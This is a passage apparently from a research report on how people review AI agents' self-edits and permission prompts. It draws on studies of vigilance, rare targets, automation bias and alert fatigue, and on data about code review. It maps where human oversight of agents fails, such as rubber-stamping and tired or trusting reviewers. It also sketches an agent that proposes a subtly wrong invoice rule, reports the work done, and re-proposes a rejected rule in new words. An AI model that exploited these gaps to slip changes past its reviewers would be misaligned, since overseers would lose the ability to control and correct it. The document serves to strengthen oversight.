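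The explanation that comes with a proposal could help or hurt the review, and the Cisco study has the only evidence here on this question. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added notes explaining the change. Reviewers found very few defects in these changes, and never more than 30 per 1,000 lines. SmartBear thought that writing the notes may have led authors to find and fix their own mistakes, or that the notes may have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. After reading a sample of these reviews, the company favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and raised questions about other parts of the code. Conley found the second more plausible from his own experience, and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in lines with notes, which the study didn't report.

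The second explanation is more worrying because an agent always supplies a reason for its edit. Writing notes helps only if it makes the author recheck the work, and an agent may produce the edit and the reason together without checking either. A reviewer who checked only the stated reason for the invoice rule would have missed the 2% limit.

The detection rates from the experiments are also hard to apply to self-edits. Both of the defects that Fregnan and colleagues planted were visible in the code. Anyone who compared the discount rule with the documentation above it could see that it left out a group of customers. The fault in a self-edit may not show until the agent applies the new text in a later task, so half is probably an optimistic guess for the share of bad self-edits that a reviewer would catch. But an accountant reading a rule about invoices knows far more about the subject than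 a volunteer reading someone else's shipping code, and will see at once that some rules are wrong. Finding out which difference matters more would require planting errors in a real queue of self-edits.

The effect of time should carry over to reviewing self-edits, since it doesn't depend on what the reviewer is reading. In the Cisco data, reviewers found defects at a fairly steady rate per hour, so those who hurried through the same amount of code would have found fewer. Reviewing self-edits probably depends on time even more, because much of the work is looking things up, which a reviewer under pressure can skip. The case for stopping after exactly 60 minutes is much weaker, and rests more on general research into attention than on SmartBear's measurements.

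The findings on memory probably apply to self-edits as well. Working memory mattered for defects that require combining several parts of the code, and these closely resemble a conflict between two instruction files. Self-edit reviewers may find the task harder, since Baum and colleagues put everything participants needed on one page, whereas a conflicting instruction may be in a file the reviewer hasn't opened. Reading more widely before judging the details might help. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* summarises two eye-tracking experiments in which people who first spent longer reading through the whole code then found the defect faster. But careful readers may just be better at finding defects, so this doesn't prove that reading the whole skill first would make a hurried reviewer more accurate.

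Order is likely to matter in a queue, though perhaps less than it does within one code change. A reviewer can approve a pull request without opening its last file, but in a queue she has to decide on each proposal and can take breaks between them. Many people will still start at the top. Bacchelli reports that reviewers opened the first file shown in more than half of all reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves were to the next file in the list. Someone who works through 50 drafts from top to bottom every Friday would be most tired near the end of the list each time. If the software always listed edits to payment rules under a heading near the bottom, she would always review them when she was most tired.

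## Experiments on people approving a machine's proposals

Approving an agent's commands is much like reviewing its self-edits, because in both cases a person decides on one machine-made proposal after another, usually while trying to get something else done. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each faced one clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Older experiments on attention, rare targets and automated aids offer several explanations for such a result, and tiredness is probably not the main one.

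### The test of permission prompts

In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a model that blocks actions it flags as risky. Anthropic wanted to know whether the classifier was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

A research vendor recruited the testers, whom Anthropic describes as professionals, for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

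The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including all but six of those the testers refused. Its block rate stayed flat over a session, while the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts.

This decline looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap, or how many testers had passed 50 prompts by then. If the timing was random, the decline probably reflects the effect of a long session. Otherwise, the testers who had passed 50 prompts may have differed from the rest from the start, since people who approve everything immediately get through more prompts in an hour. Fatigue also doesn't explain most of the result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

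Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their 13.6% refusal rate for dangerous commands can't be compared with chance. Ordinary users of Claude Code refuse 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous one. After 50 prompts, they would be refusing 5% of dangerous commands and 3% of harmless ones, which is close to rubber-stamping.

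### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells the product that did well in the test, and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Willison (2026), commenting on the announcement in a piece also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, finds the result about people easy to believe, writing that "Confirmation fatigue is real." He is more cautious about Anthropic's claims for the classifier. He notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for independent confirmation that it resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

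The artificial setting may have made people look like worse reviewers than they are. A tester has little reason to stop a command that would wipe a disposable practice environment, so some may have noticed the danger and approved the command anyway because they didn't care. Anthropic gives no reading times and doesn't say whether anyone asked the testers afterwards what they had noticed. Stakes affect this kind of performance. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people earned different amounts for finding different targets. Higher rewards for the rare ones helped people find them quickly and accurately, although rarity had a stronger influence than reward. Programmers protecting their own files would presumably refuse more than 13.6%. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which ought to have made them more careful than someone working alone.

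Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the test, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit their work. A model, not a person, graded the harm. Some users in manual mode have also switched off the prompts for whole classes of commands, so they may never have been asked to approve the harmful action.

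The main difference between these experiments and the review of self-edits is that the experiments tested commands, whereas a self-edit is a piece of text. Anyone who read the planted commands and knew what they did could see that they were dangerous. The invoice rule from the first section looks sensible until the reviewer opens the session behind it. People who miss an obvious danger in a prompt are unlikely to do better with a hidden one in the same kind of prompt. But reviewers of self-edits might get a different kind of prompt, and the records of ordinary use suggest that this could matter a good deal.

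### Prompts and plans in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Neither rate by itself shows that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably routine, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule, a standing permission for certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python to run whatever the agent gives them, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with an allow-rule. A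 quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

These users may have been paying full attention when they decided that the prompts weren't worth answering. Their rules also make the 97% harder to interpret, because it covers only the commands that still produced a prompt. The equivalent in a queue of self-edits is a setting that approves every edit of a certain kind. For example, an agent with blanket permission to edit its invoice skill doesn't need approval for the 2% rule.

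Users respond very differently to plans, rejecting 39% of them when Claude sets out what it intends to do and asks for approval. One explanation is that a plan is easier to review well than a command. It describes the whole task in ordinary language, so the user can compare it with what she wanted. A command shows one step, often in notation that takes expertise to read, and its safety may depend on steps the user has forgotten or hasn't seen yet. A plan also arrives before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task, whereas a command interrupts her while she is doing something else.

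But the 39% measures how often people reject plans, not how many bad plans they catch. Plans may be wrong more often than commands. Many rejections are probably requests for a different approach, from users who would have been unhappy with the result but not harmed by it. Users also lose little by sending back a plan before work starts, while refusing a command can stall work that is half done. There are also far fewer plans than commands. Anthropic says that prompts can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, and a user who saw that many plans might approve 97% of those too. Anthropic planted its dangerous commands only in prompts, so separating these explanations would require an experiment that plants the same fault in both plans and prompts and varies how many of each a person sees.

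Self-edits can be presented like permission prompts or like plans. OpenClaw's July approval prompt resembled a permission prompt, with a short description and some counts. Its later list of drafts is more like a set of plans, which users open when they choose and read as text with the changes marked. If the form of the request explains much of the difference between 3% and 39%, the layout of the review page could matter as much as how carefully the reviewer reads it.

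### Attention over a long session

Mackworth (1948) began the experimental study of how attention declines. In his best-known task, people watched a hand move in steps around a clock-like dial and reported its rare double steps. The share they detected fell by about a tenth in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of such work, reproduces early results from three laboratories. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% at one laboratory and from around 70% to just over 50% at the other two, all within two hours.

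Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or information about one's own performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect. When Jenkins (1958) interrupted people for 30 seconds every five minutes, their performance declined much less than that of people he didn't interrupt.

A falling detection rate can mean several things, and since the 1960s researchers have used signal detection theory to separate them. The theory describes a person's decisions with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well she can tell a bad item from a good one. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence she wants before she calls an item bad. If her impressions of good and bad items vary along two bell curves of equal width, then

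detection rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false rejection rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a higher one means more reluctance to reject. The invented reviewers below show how the two rates change. The rested reviewer has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. The reluctant one differs only in having a c of 1, and the less discerning one only in having a d′ of 1.

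| Reviewer | Bad proposals rejected | Good proposals rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rested | 84% | 16% |
| As discerning, but more reluctant to reject | 50% | 2% |
| Less discerning, but no more reluctant | 69% | 31% |
| Rested, but approves half the proposals unread | 42% | 8% |

The last three reviewers all catch fewer bad proposals than the first, but for different reasons. The reluctant reviewer still sees the faults but doubts that they justify a rejection. The less discerning one confuses good and bad proposals. The last one is fully able to judge proposals when she looks at them, but she doesn't always look. Nobody could tell from the detection rate alone which of these had happened, and the same is true of Anthropic's fall from 17% to 5%.

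Researchers still disagree about which change causes the vigilance decrement. Broadbent and Gregory (1963) attributed the effect of time to a stricter criterion, although their participants didn't show the usual fall in detections. J. Mackworth and Taylor (1963) found that sensitivity declined, even when the task ruled out an effect of the criterion. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked whether one was slightly larger. Sensitivity held steady over time, but people became more reluctant to report a target, especially when targets were rare. Some early investigators thought that sensitivity suffers mainly when items come quickly. *The vigilance decrement* notes that later work has challenged this, partly because people who look away or daydream miss targets and raise few false alarms, which resembles a stricter criterion combined with lower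 sensitivity. The fourth reviewer in the table shows this pattern. She left half the proposals unread, but someone who didn't know that would calculate a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 0.8 from her results.

This research applies only partly to self-edits. Mackworth's signals lasted a moment, so anyone who looked away missed them, whereas a draft stays in the queue until someone deals with it. A person who receives two drafts a day isn't keeping watch. The decline should matter more to someone who clears 50 drafts in one sitting, or to an employee who reviews self-edits from many agents as a large part of her job. Short breaks would be an easy precaution for both, and reminders to concentrate probably wouldn't help.

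### When bad proposals are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search hundreds of cluttered pictures for tools among other objects, imitating airport baggage screening. They called people's performance when tools were rare "disturbingly inaccurate". Lowering the share of pictures that contained a tool from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to a summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

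Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it has been replicated many times. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 1% to 30% of trials to one with targets in 40% to 60%. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity did not change reliably. Like the second reviewer in the table, they could still tell targets from non-targets but wanted more evidence before reporting one.

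The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies found larger effects than large ones, which can happen when researchers publish striking results and leave the others unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also lacked the necessary data for more than half of the roughly 140 effects that qualified. But professional searchers showed the effect about as strongly as novices did, and *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports it outside the laboratory.

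The best evidence from real work comes from a breast screening service at an urban hospital. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload over nine months, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a special session, where half of the cases were positive, and missed 12%. The special session was also plainly a test and took place away from the daily routine, so the rarity of cancer in the ordinary workload may not explain the whole difference.

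People miss more targets when targets are rare overall, and they also miss more of the particular kinds that are rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 forbidden items in luggage. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer of self-edits might likewise become good at noticing clumsy wording, which she sees every day, but miss a once-a-year edit that lets the agent spend money without asking.

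The effect is weaker in certain tasks if the software lets people correct their last answer. In these tasks people press the "no target" key so often that they begin to press it by habit, and they can catch these slips afterward. An Undo button on a review page would help with similar slips, but it would not help a reviewer who looked at the invoice rule and found it acceptable.

Feedback matters more. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, telling people after every trial whether they had been right surprisingly made them even more reluctant to report rare targets. Most of the feedback in such a task confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn how rare the targets are. In several experiments, including one on matching photographs of unfamiliar faces, this reluctance appeared only when people received feedback.

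The effect sometimes reverses. When people sort items into two categories without feedback and one category becomes scarce, they may start to include items in it that they would previously have left out. A reviewer who rarely sees a dangerous edit might therefore start rejecting harmless ones. This reversal is well established in sorting tasks, but Caruso and colleagues describe no reliable version of it in visual search.

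It is hard to predict which of these patterns a reviewer of self-edits would follow. She rarely learns whether her approvals were right, so the laboratory effect may overstate her problem, but what she does learn may mislead her. If she approves the invoice rule and no supplier exploits it for six months, her approval will seem right all that time. Nobody has published the share of self-edits that are bad, but the 10% used for illustration in the first section would already be low enough to cause concern. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% or fewer of the pictures contain one.

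These people were looking for objects in pictures, and nobody knows how much of the effect remains when the task is to understand a paragraph. The face-matching results suggest that the effect isn't limited to searching. But someone who reads an edit slowly enough to understand it has more chances to notice a fault than someone who glances at a suitcase, so the effect is most likely to carry over to reviewers who only skim.

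### Following the machine

The searchers in those experiments received no recommendations from a machine, but an agent that proposes a self-edit is also recommending that someone approve it. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA studied how such recommendations affect people and named two kinds of error. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. A commission error happens when someone follows the machine's advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence.

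Skitka's report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions on what to press. Over eight flights and 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

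Students with the aid missed an average of 41% of the six events it failed to announce (2.44 events), while students without an aid missed 3% (0.18 events). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time (an average of 3.92 out of six), although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, the averages were 83 and 72. Subtracting these from the overall averages shows that, on the other 12 events, students with the aid got fewer than six right, while students without it got nearly all of them right. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would correctly conclude that people did better with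 the machine, but would miss that they did much worse when it was wrong.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They followed it even though they believed that roughly one instruction in five was wrong. Those who gave higher estimates of its error rate made fewer errors themselves. Errors were more common among students who said that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map, and among those who thought that it made them more accurate. Skitka calls these results contradictory. One reading is that the students' opinion of the aid mattered less than whether they saw checking it as their job.

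A second experiment tested several ways of reducing these errors, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference, nor did telling people in training that they must check the aid's instructions. A second person didn't help either, but this was a weak test because the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve and only the pilot could press the buttons. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but left omission errors unchanged. With about eight crews in each combination of conditions, the experiment could easily have missed small benefits.

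People can follow bad advice for different reasons. They may not look at the contradicting evidence, may look and decide that the machine knows better, or may look at it without taking it in. For self-edits, the reason affects which remedies help. Putting Maria's original message beside the proposed invoice rule would help a reviewer who hadn't opened the session, but it would do less for one who had read the message and assumed the agent must have had some other reason for choosing 2%.

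Approving a bad self-edit is a commission error, and it is harder to avoid than the ones in Skitka's simulator. Her students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge that was always accurate, while the evidence against a self-edit may be in an old conversation or another file. The agent also argues for its proposal, whereas the students' aid only gave instructions. The reviewer is better off in one respect, because the students had to operate a joystick throughout, while a reviewer who sets aside half an hour for the queue can give it her full attention. Someone who approves drafts on her phone between meetings is closer to the students' position.

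Reviewers can also make omission errors when they rely on an automatic check to warn them. OpenClaw's scanner, for instance, would probably not have flagged the invoice rule. A reviewer who assumes the text is fine because no warning appeared is making the same mistake as the students. This is a reason for a review page to show what a scan covered, as well as whether the proposal passed it.

### Telling fatigue, rarity and trust apart

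All of these causes could have affected Anthropic's testers and grown stronger over a session. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester was more tired. She had also seen dozens of harmless commands in a row, which would have taught her that dangerous ones were rare, and had watched the agent work competently throughout. The fall from 17% to 5% doesn't show which cause mattered most.

A modified version of the test could separate the effects of fatigue, the rarity of dangerous commands, and trust in the agent. Suppose the vendor gave half of the testers a 20-minute break after 50 prompts and only then showed them the dangerous command. If their refusals went back up to 17%, fatigue would be the likely cause of the drop. If refusals stayed at 5%, the testers had probably learned to expect nothing dangerous or had come to trust the agent. The vendor could also show another group several bad commands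 early on. If these testers then caught more of the later ones, either rarity or trust could be responsible, because bad commands teach people both that faults are common and that the agent makes them. To separate those two, the vendor could tell some testers that a colleague had written the commands and keep everything else the same.

An organisation that reviews self-edits has the same problem on a smaller scale, because each cause needs a different remedy. Tired reviewers need shorter sessions or more breaks. Reviewers who almost never see a bad proposal may need to be shown some deliberately, though this is hard to get right. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to counter the prevalence effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but they also raised false alarms.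 Reviewers who rely too much on the agent need to see the evidence and have some experience of how the agent goes wrong.

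## Records and surveys from hospitals and software companies

Hospitals and software companies keep records of how people respond to warnings and review requests over years of real work. At one software company, the volume of code tripled and people closely reviewed a much smaller share of it, but the share of changes developers later undid did not rise. In medicine, where the same problem has been recorded for longer, clinicians dismiss most of the warnings their software gives them, often rightly.

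### Overridden alerts in medicine

When a clinician prescribes a drug, many electronic record systems check it against the patient's other drugs and known allergies, and display an alert if there may be a problem. The clinician can then change the order or override the alert. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier review that found override rates between 49% and 96%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) reports that clinicians in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts. The software displayed 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, so clinicians could hardly have prescribed anything if they had changed the order at every alert.

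An alert warns against something the clinician wants to do, whereas a self-edit is a change that the agent itself recommends. In both cases a person can let the action go ahead with a single click, but the number of clicks does not necessarily measure carelessness.

Many overrides of drug interaction alerts are correct. A doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs together for years, or may already plan to monitor the patient for the side effect. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, whose software had been set up to show few unimportant warnings. Clinicians there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts about drug interactions. The researchers then examined 496 overrides, eight from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. Many of the other 158 were serious mistakes,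 which exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart.

If the same proportion held for all the overrides in those practices, clinicians would have wrongly dismissed about 19% of all alerts, though they overrode 60%. The true figure may differ because the sample came only from the clinicians with the highest override rates.

An override rate can also change when clinicians' judgement hasn't. If the Harvard practices had added 10,000 pointless warnings and the clinicians had correctly dismissed every one, the override rate would have risen from 60% to 71% with no additional mistakes. This is why Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, set out to review whether overrides were appropriate as well as how often they occurred. Approval rates for self-edits have the same weakness,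 but hospital researchers can at least check a sample of decisions against patient charts.

### Repetition and the number of alerts

People usually blame high override rates on alert fatigue, a term that Ancker and colleagues point out covers two different ideas. One is overload, in which clinicians get too much information to sort the useful alerts from the useless ones, and so need fewer useless alerts. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less and less to the same alert as they get used to it. Desensitised clinicians might respond to a new design.

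The researchers tested both ideas with records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City between 2010 and mid-2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. They accepted under 1% of the drug alerts, too few for the researchers to learn much about what lowered acceptance further. The reminders were more informative because the typical clinician accepted about 19% of them.

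Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with the acceptance rate 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, shown to the same clinician for the same patient within a year. The acceptance rate was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no detectable difference.

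The first of these effects could be large enough that adding reminders reduces the number a clinician acts on. As a rough example, suppose she sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20%, or 0.6 per visit. Two more reminders would reduce the acceptance rate to 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 10%, so she would accept only about 0.5 of the five.

That calculation assumes that the additional reminders caused the lower acceptance, which the study can't establish because it compared different clinicians. Low acceptance could instead cause the repeats, because if a clinician ignores a reminder to vaccinate a patient, the software will probably show it again at the next visit. The workload finding is also easy to overstate, because visits per year partly measure whether someone works full time, and a part-time doctor can be just as rushed on the days she works.

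The researchers followed six newly introduced reminders and 46 clinicians and found no sign of desensitisation. Acceptance did not start high and then decline, though the test was small. They also cite an earlier study in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Perhaps people tire of only some alerts.

For self-edits, the finding about repetition is the most worth acting on. If an agent proposes a slightly reworded version of the 2% invoice rule a week after Maria's colleague rejected it, the new proposal is like a repeated alert. Software could easily compare each new proposal with those people have already refused. It would still have to show the reviewer any real difference, because the new version might be the narrower rule she had asked for.

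In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared at the wrong moment, such as when they had just opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Some also felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A hospital that surveyed its staff about alert fatigue would therefore get reassuring answers from staff who no longer rely on the alerts. Reviewers who approve every self-edit unread could likewise report that the job is easy.

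### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it attributed about 90% of new pull requests to AI, based on its own labels.

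The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

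To show how the amount of reviewing changed, the table below applies the company's percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests. The results are approximate because the percentages are rounded and may not cover exactly the same months as the growth figure.

| What people did with the pull request | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
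| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

People did more reviews than before, including more with comments. But there were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so commented reviews per person barely changed, while silent approvals per person nearly doubled. The company's records for individuals follow the same pattern. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

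Each person seems to have had a fixed capacity for careful review, so the additional code did not get any. But three commented reviews a month is not much work. The reviewers were also writing about twice as many pull requests of their own, which would have left less time for reviewing other people's. Alternatively, fewer changes may have needed a comment because the automated reviewer had already pointed out what a person would have said. A reviewer can also approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong.

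The company had also decided that some of the unreviewed code didn't need a human reviewer. Late in the period, it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval instead.

Reviewers were not simply lenient with AI-written code, either. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target came in, pull requests labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. The decline in human review seems to have affected all code, whether written by people or AI.

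Before the increase, the slowest tenth of the pull requests that received comments took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to the merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Waiting times across all pull requests recovered sooner, mainly because fewer of them went through a commented review, which seems to be how the company coped.

### Reverts did not rise

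Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before, and that share did not rise when individual developers began using AI. If weaker review had let through many more bad changes, the share should have risen. He et al. estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, a developer made 1.4 times as many reverts as before but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

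The researchers also found that in the week or two after an AI-written change was merged into the main code, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. The share of pull requests that the company eventually merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. Over the same period, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61 and human review declined, with no visible rise in failures.

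This is serious evidence against the view that a drop in human review soon leads to bad software. Much of the lost review may never have caught anything important, since three quarters of the defects that Mäntylä and Lassenius sorted had no effect on how the software behaved. The automated reviewer may have caught many of the rest, and the company may have chosen sensibly which changes didn't need human review. If so, its engineers were right to spend their time on other work.

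He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, because each of these measures can miss a good deal. For example, if reviewers become less strict, more bad changes get merged and the merge rate still looks healthy.

A revert happens only after someone has noticed a fault, traced it to a particular change and decided to undo it. Developers often write a fix instead. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times at April 2026 usage, faster than total pull requests per developer. Part of that growth may be an artefact, since the researchers identified fixes largely from titles, and AI tools write clearer titles than people do. The researchers also had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they can't say whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Their check for early repairs would miss a fix that a colleague made, or one that came two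 months later.

If the percentage of reverts stays the same while the volume triples, the company still has about three times as many reverts. For self-edits, the number may matter more than the percentage, because accepted edits accumulate in the same few instruction files, where thirty bad rules will do more damage than ten, however many good rules surround them.

Self-edits are also less likely than code changes to cause the problems that lead to a revert. Faulty code often crashes, fails a test or annoys a customer. Under the invoice rule, the agent would overpay some suppliers by a percent or two and report that it had finished. If nobody at Maria's company ever undid a self-edit, it could be because the edits were good or because no one had compared the payments with the orders.

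This is one company's history, with no similar company for comparison. Public software projects may be moving the other way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests written by agents on GitHub, a website that hosts many software projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share was falling toward 14%, the usual rate for changes written by people. The projects apparently trusted the agents at first and then grew more careful.

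But Agarwal and colleagues warn that such results depend on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the changes was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's changes if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she counts as the author. Self-edits raise the same question, because when Maria approves a rule that her own complaint prompted, she is both checking the agent's work and approving her own request.

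### What reviewers say about their work

Records like these don't include the reviewers' reasons. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers for theirs in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a study at a large multinational company where developers have wide access to AI. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. About 9% of the people they emailed answered, and those frustrated with reviewing may have been more likely to do so. Each person saw only some of the questions, so the figures below on how reviewing has changed come from a few hundred answers each.

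Most respondents (71%) agreed that their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns, such as a change's design and intent, while 14% disagreed. The interviews suggest two reasons. AI tools now catch many small faults before a person looks, so reviewers can think about the design. There is also too much code for anyone to have time to read it all line by line. Agreement in the survey could therefore reflect either an improvement in reviewing or a compromise made for lack of time.

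In the survey, 56% said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. Reviewers of self-edits need to make the same shift. The invoice rule is grammatical, clear and consistent with its stated reason, but it differs from what Maria wanted.

More than half of respondents (56%) found it harder to keep up with the volume than before AI-written code, and 22% found it easier. Nearly half (47%) said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. Many reported more pressure to review quickly, and 56% felt more drained by reviewing. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs" (pull requests).

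Forty-seven percent of respondents said that descriptions of changes lacked needed context less often than before, while 20% said more often. But 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said less often. Both results would make sense if AI now writes tidy descriptions of changes that authors don't fully understand. This is another reason not to rely on the explanation that an agent attaches to a self-edit.

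The interviews and the survey also differed on some points. Interviewees complained of seeing the same mistakes repeatedly, while survey respondents on balance reported fewer repeated mistakes than before. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with the heaviest review loads may see more of these problems. An organisation that asks only its busiest reviewers will probably get an overly negative picture, and a general survey may overlook those with the hardest work.

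None of the researchers' four measures of how much respondents used AI reviews or saw comments from them was linked to less difficulty keeping up with reviewing. People who had used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty, but this doesn't show that the tools made things worse, since people with too much to review have the most reason to try them. Most users thought the tools had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). They could still have had trouble keeping up if additional code took up all the time the tools saved. An organisation therefore can't assume that its reviewers are coping just because they have AI help.

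### Who bears the cost of review

A developer using an agent can produce a change in minutes, but someone else may need an hour to find out whether it is safe. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about this imbalance. Most had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests, and 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

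When the author hasn't explained or tested a change and nobody has agreed to look after it, the reviewer has to do that work or refuse the change. Rahman and colleagues call this missing work "reviewability debt". Many respondents had begun to refuse such changes. Two thirds required an AI-written change to pass its automated tests before they would review it, and 57% wanted a clear description of its purpose. The most common reason for postponing a review, chosen by 65%, was a vague, generic description. Only 19% said they applied the same conditions for review regardless of who or what had written the code.

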